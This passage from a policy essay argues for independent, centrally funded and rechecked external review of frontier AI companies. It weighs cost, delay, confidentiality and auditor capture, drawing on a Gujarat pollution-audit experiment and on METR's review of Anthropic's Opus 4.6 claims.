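In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. Embedded evaluators could read raw transcripts and survey answers, where METR had only summaries. But these promises don't give evaluators the right to stop a release, and a company can withdraw its promise when it becomes inconvenient.

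Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord has no legal force. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, but without a regulator like the one there, who could cut off a plant's electricity.

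### Cost, delay, access and capture

Serious outside review can be expensive, and companies may object to it for that reason. In Gujarat, the new system paid auditors nearly twice the old average price, and the rechecks cost extra. The old price is a poor baseline, though, since it was low partly because auditors skipped the work. Rechecking needs only a sample. The colleges in Gujarat repeated one reading in five, and an AI auditor could likewise rerun a random selection of tests and regrade a random selection of transcripts.

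Delay is a more serious objection. METR's review of the argument about automated research took nine weeks from start to publication, about as long as the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If every release had to wait for such a review, a company with a two-month cycle would roughly halve its pace. Some people would welcome the slowdown, but a company whose rivals face no such rule would have a strong reason to try to evade it.

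Much of the wait is avoidable. METR's main complaints about the survey were that it had too few respondents, a poor choice of answers and leading headings. A reviewer could have pointed these out before any employee took the survey. Reviewers could approve the test design while the model was still in training, leaving only the results and the conclusion for the last weeks. They would then have to be careful not to judge too leniently a plan they had helped write.

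Companies also have legitimate reasons to limit access, such as protecting trade secrets or information that could help an attacker. The experience with Opus 4.6 suggests that confidential access can address much of this concern. METR read all five redacted passages in the sabotage report and agreed that publishing them would harm Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, though it thought Anthropic could safely release some information from one of them.

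When access is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewer instead of the company, because it can't see the reviewer's evidence. A second organisation with the same access could repeat a random part of the review, as the colleges did in Gujarat. Few companies would welcome another set of outsiders, but the repeat reviews would give the first reviewer a reason to be careful, and the public would learn how often the two disagree.

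The last objection is that reviewers come to share the interests of the companies they review. METR needs developers' permission to see private evidence, and a harsh review could make developers less likely to invite it back. The risk may be even greater for embedded evaluators, because they work every day beside the people whose claims they judge. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who suggest that auditors can't remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

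The Gujarat results are fairly good evidence against the strong form of this worry. Auditors who had been slanting their reports for years became much more truthful when someone other than the audited firm assigned and paid them, so their bias could be corrected. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows that a reviewer who depends on a company's goodwill can still publish an unwelcome verdict, at least when the company tolerates it.

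Copying the remedy would be harder because far fewer organisations can judge whether a leading AI model is dangerous. More than 30 audit firms worked in the experiment each year, so a plant could not easily predict which one it would get. If only three organisations were qualified to review AI models, random assignment would send each of them back to the same company about every third time, and a company that disliked one of them would still have to deal with it regularly. Payment from a central fund doesn't need a large pool of auditors, and rechecks need only one other qualified organisation. A regulator could therefore start with central funding and rechecks, and add random assignment once more reviewers had the necessary skills.
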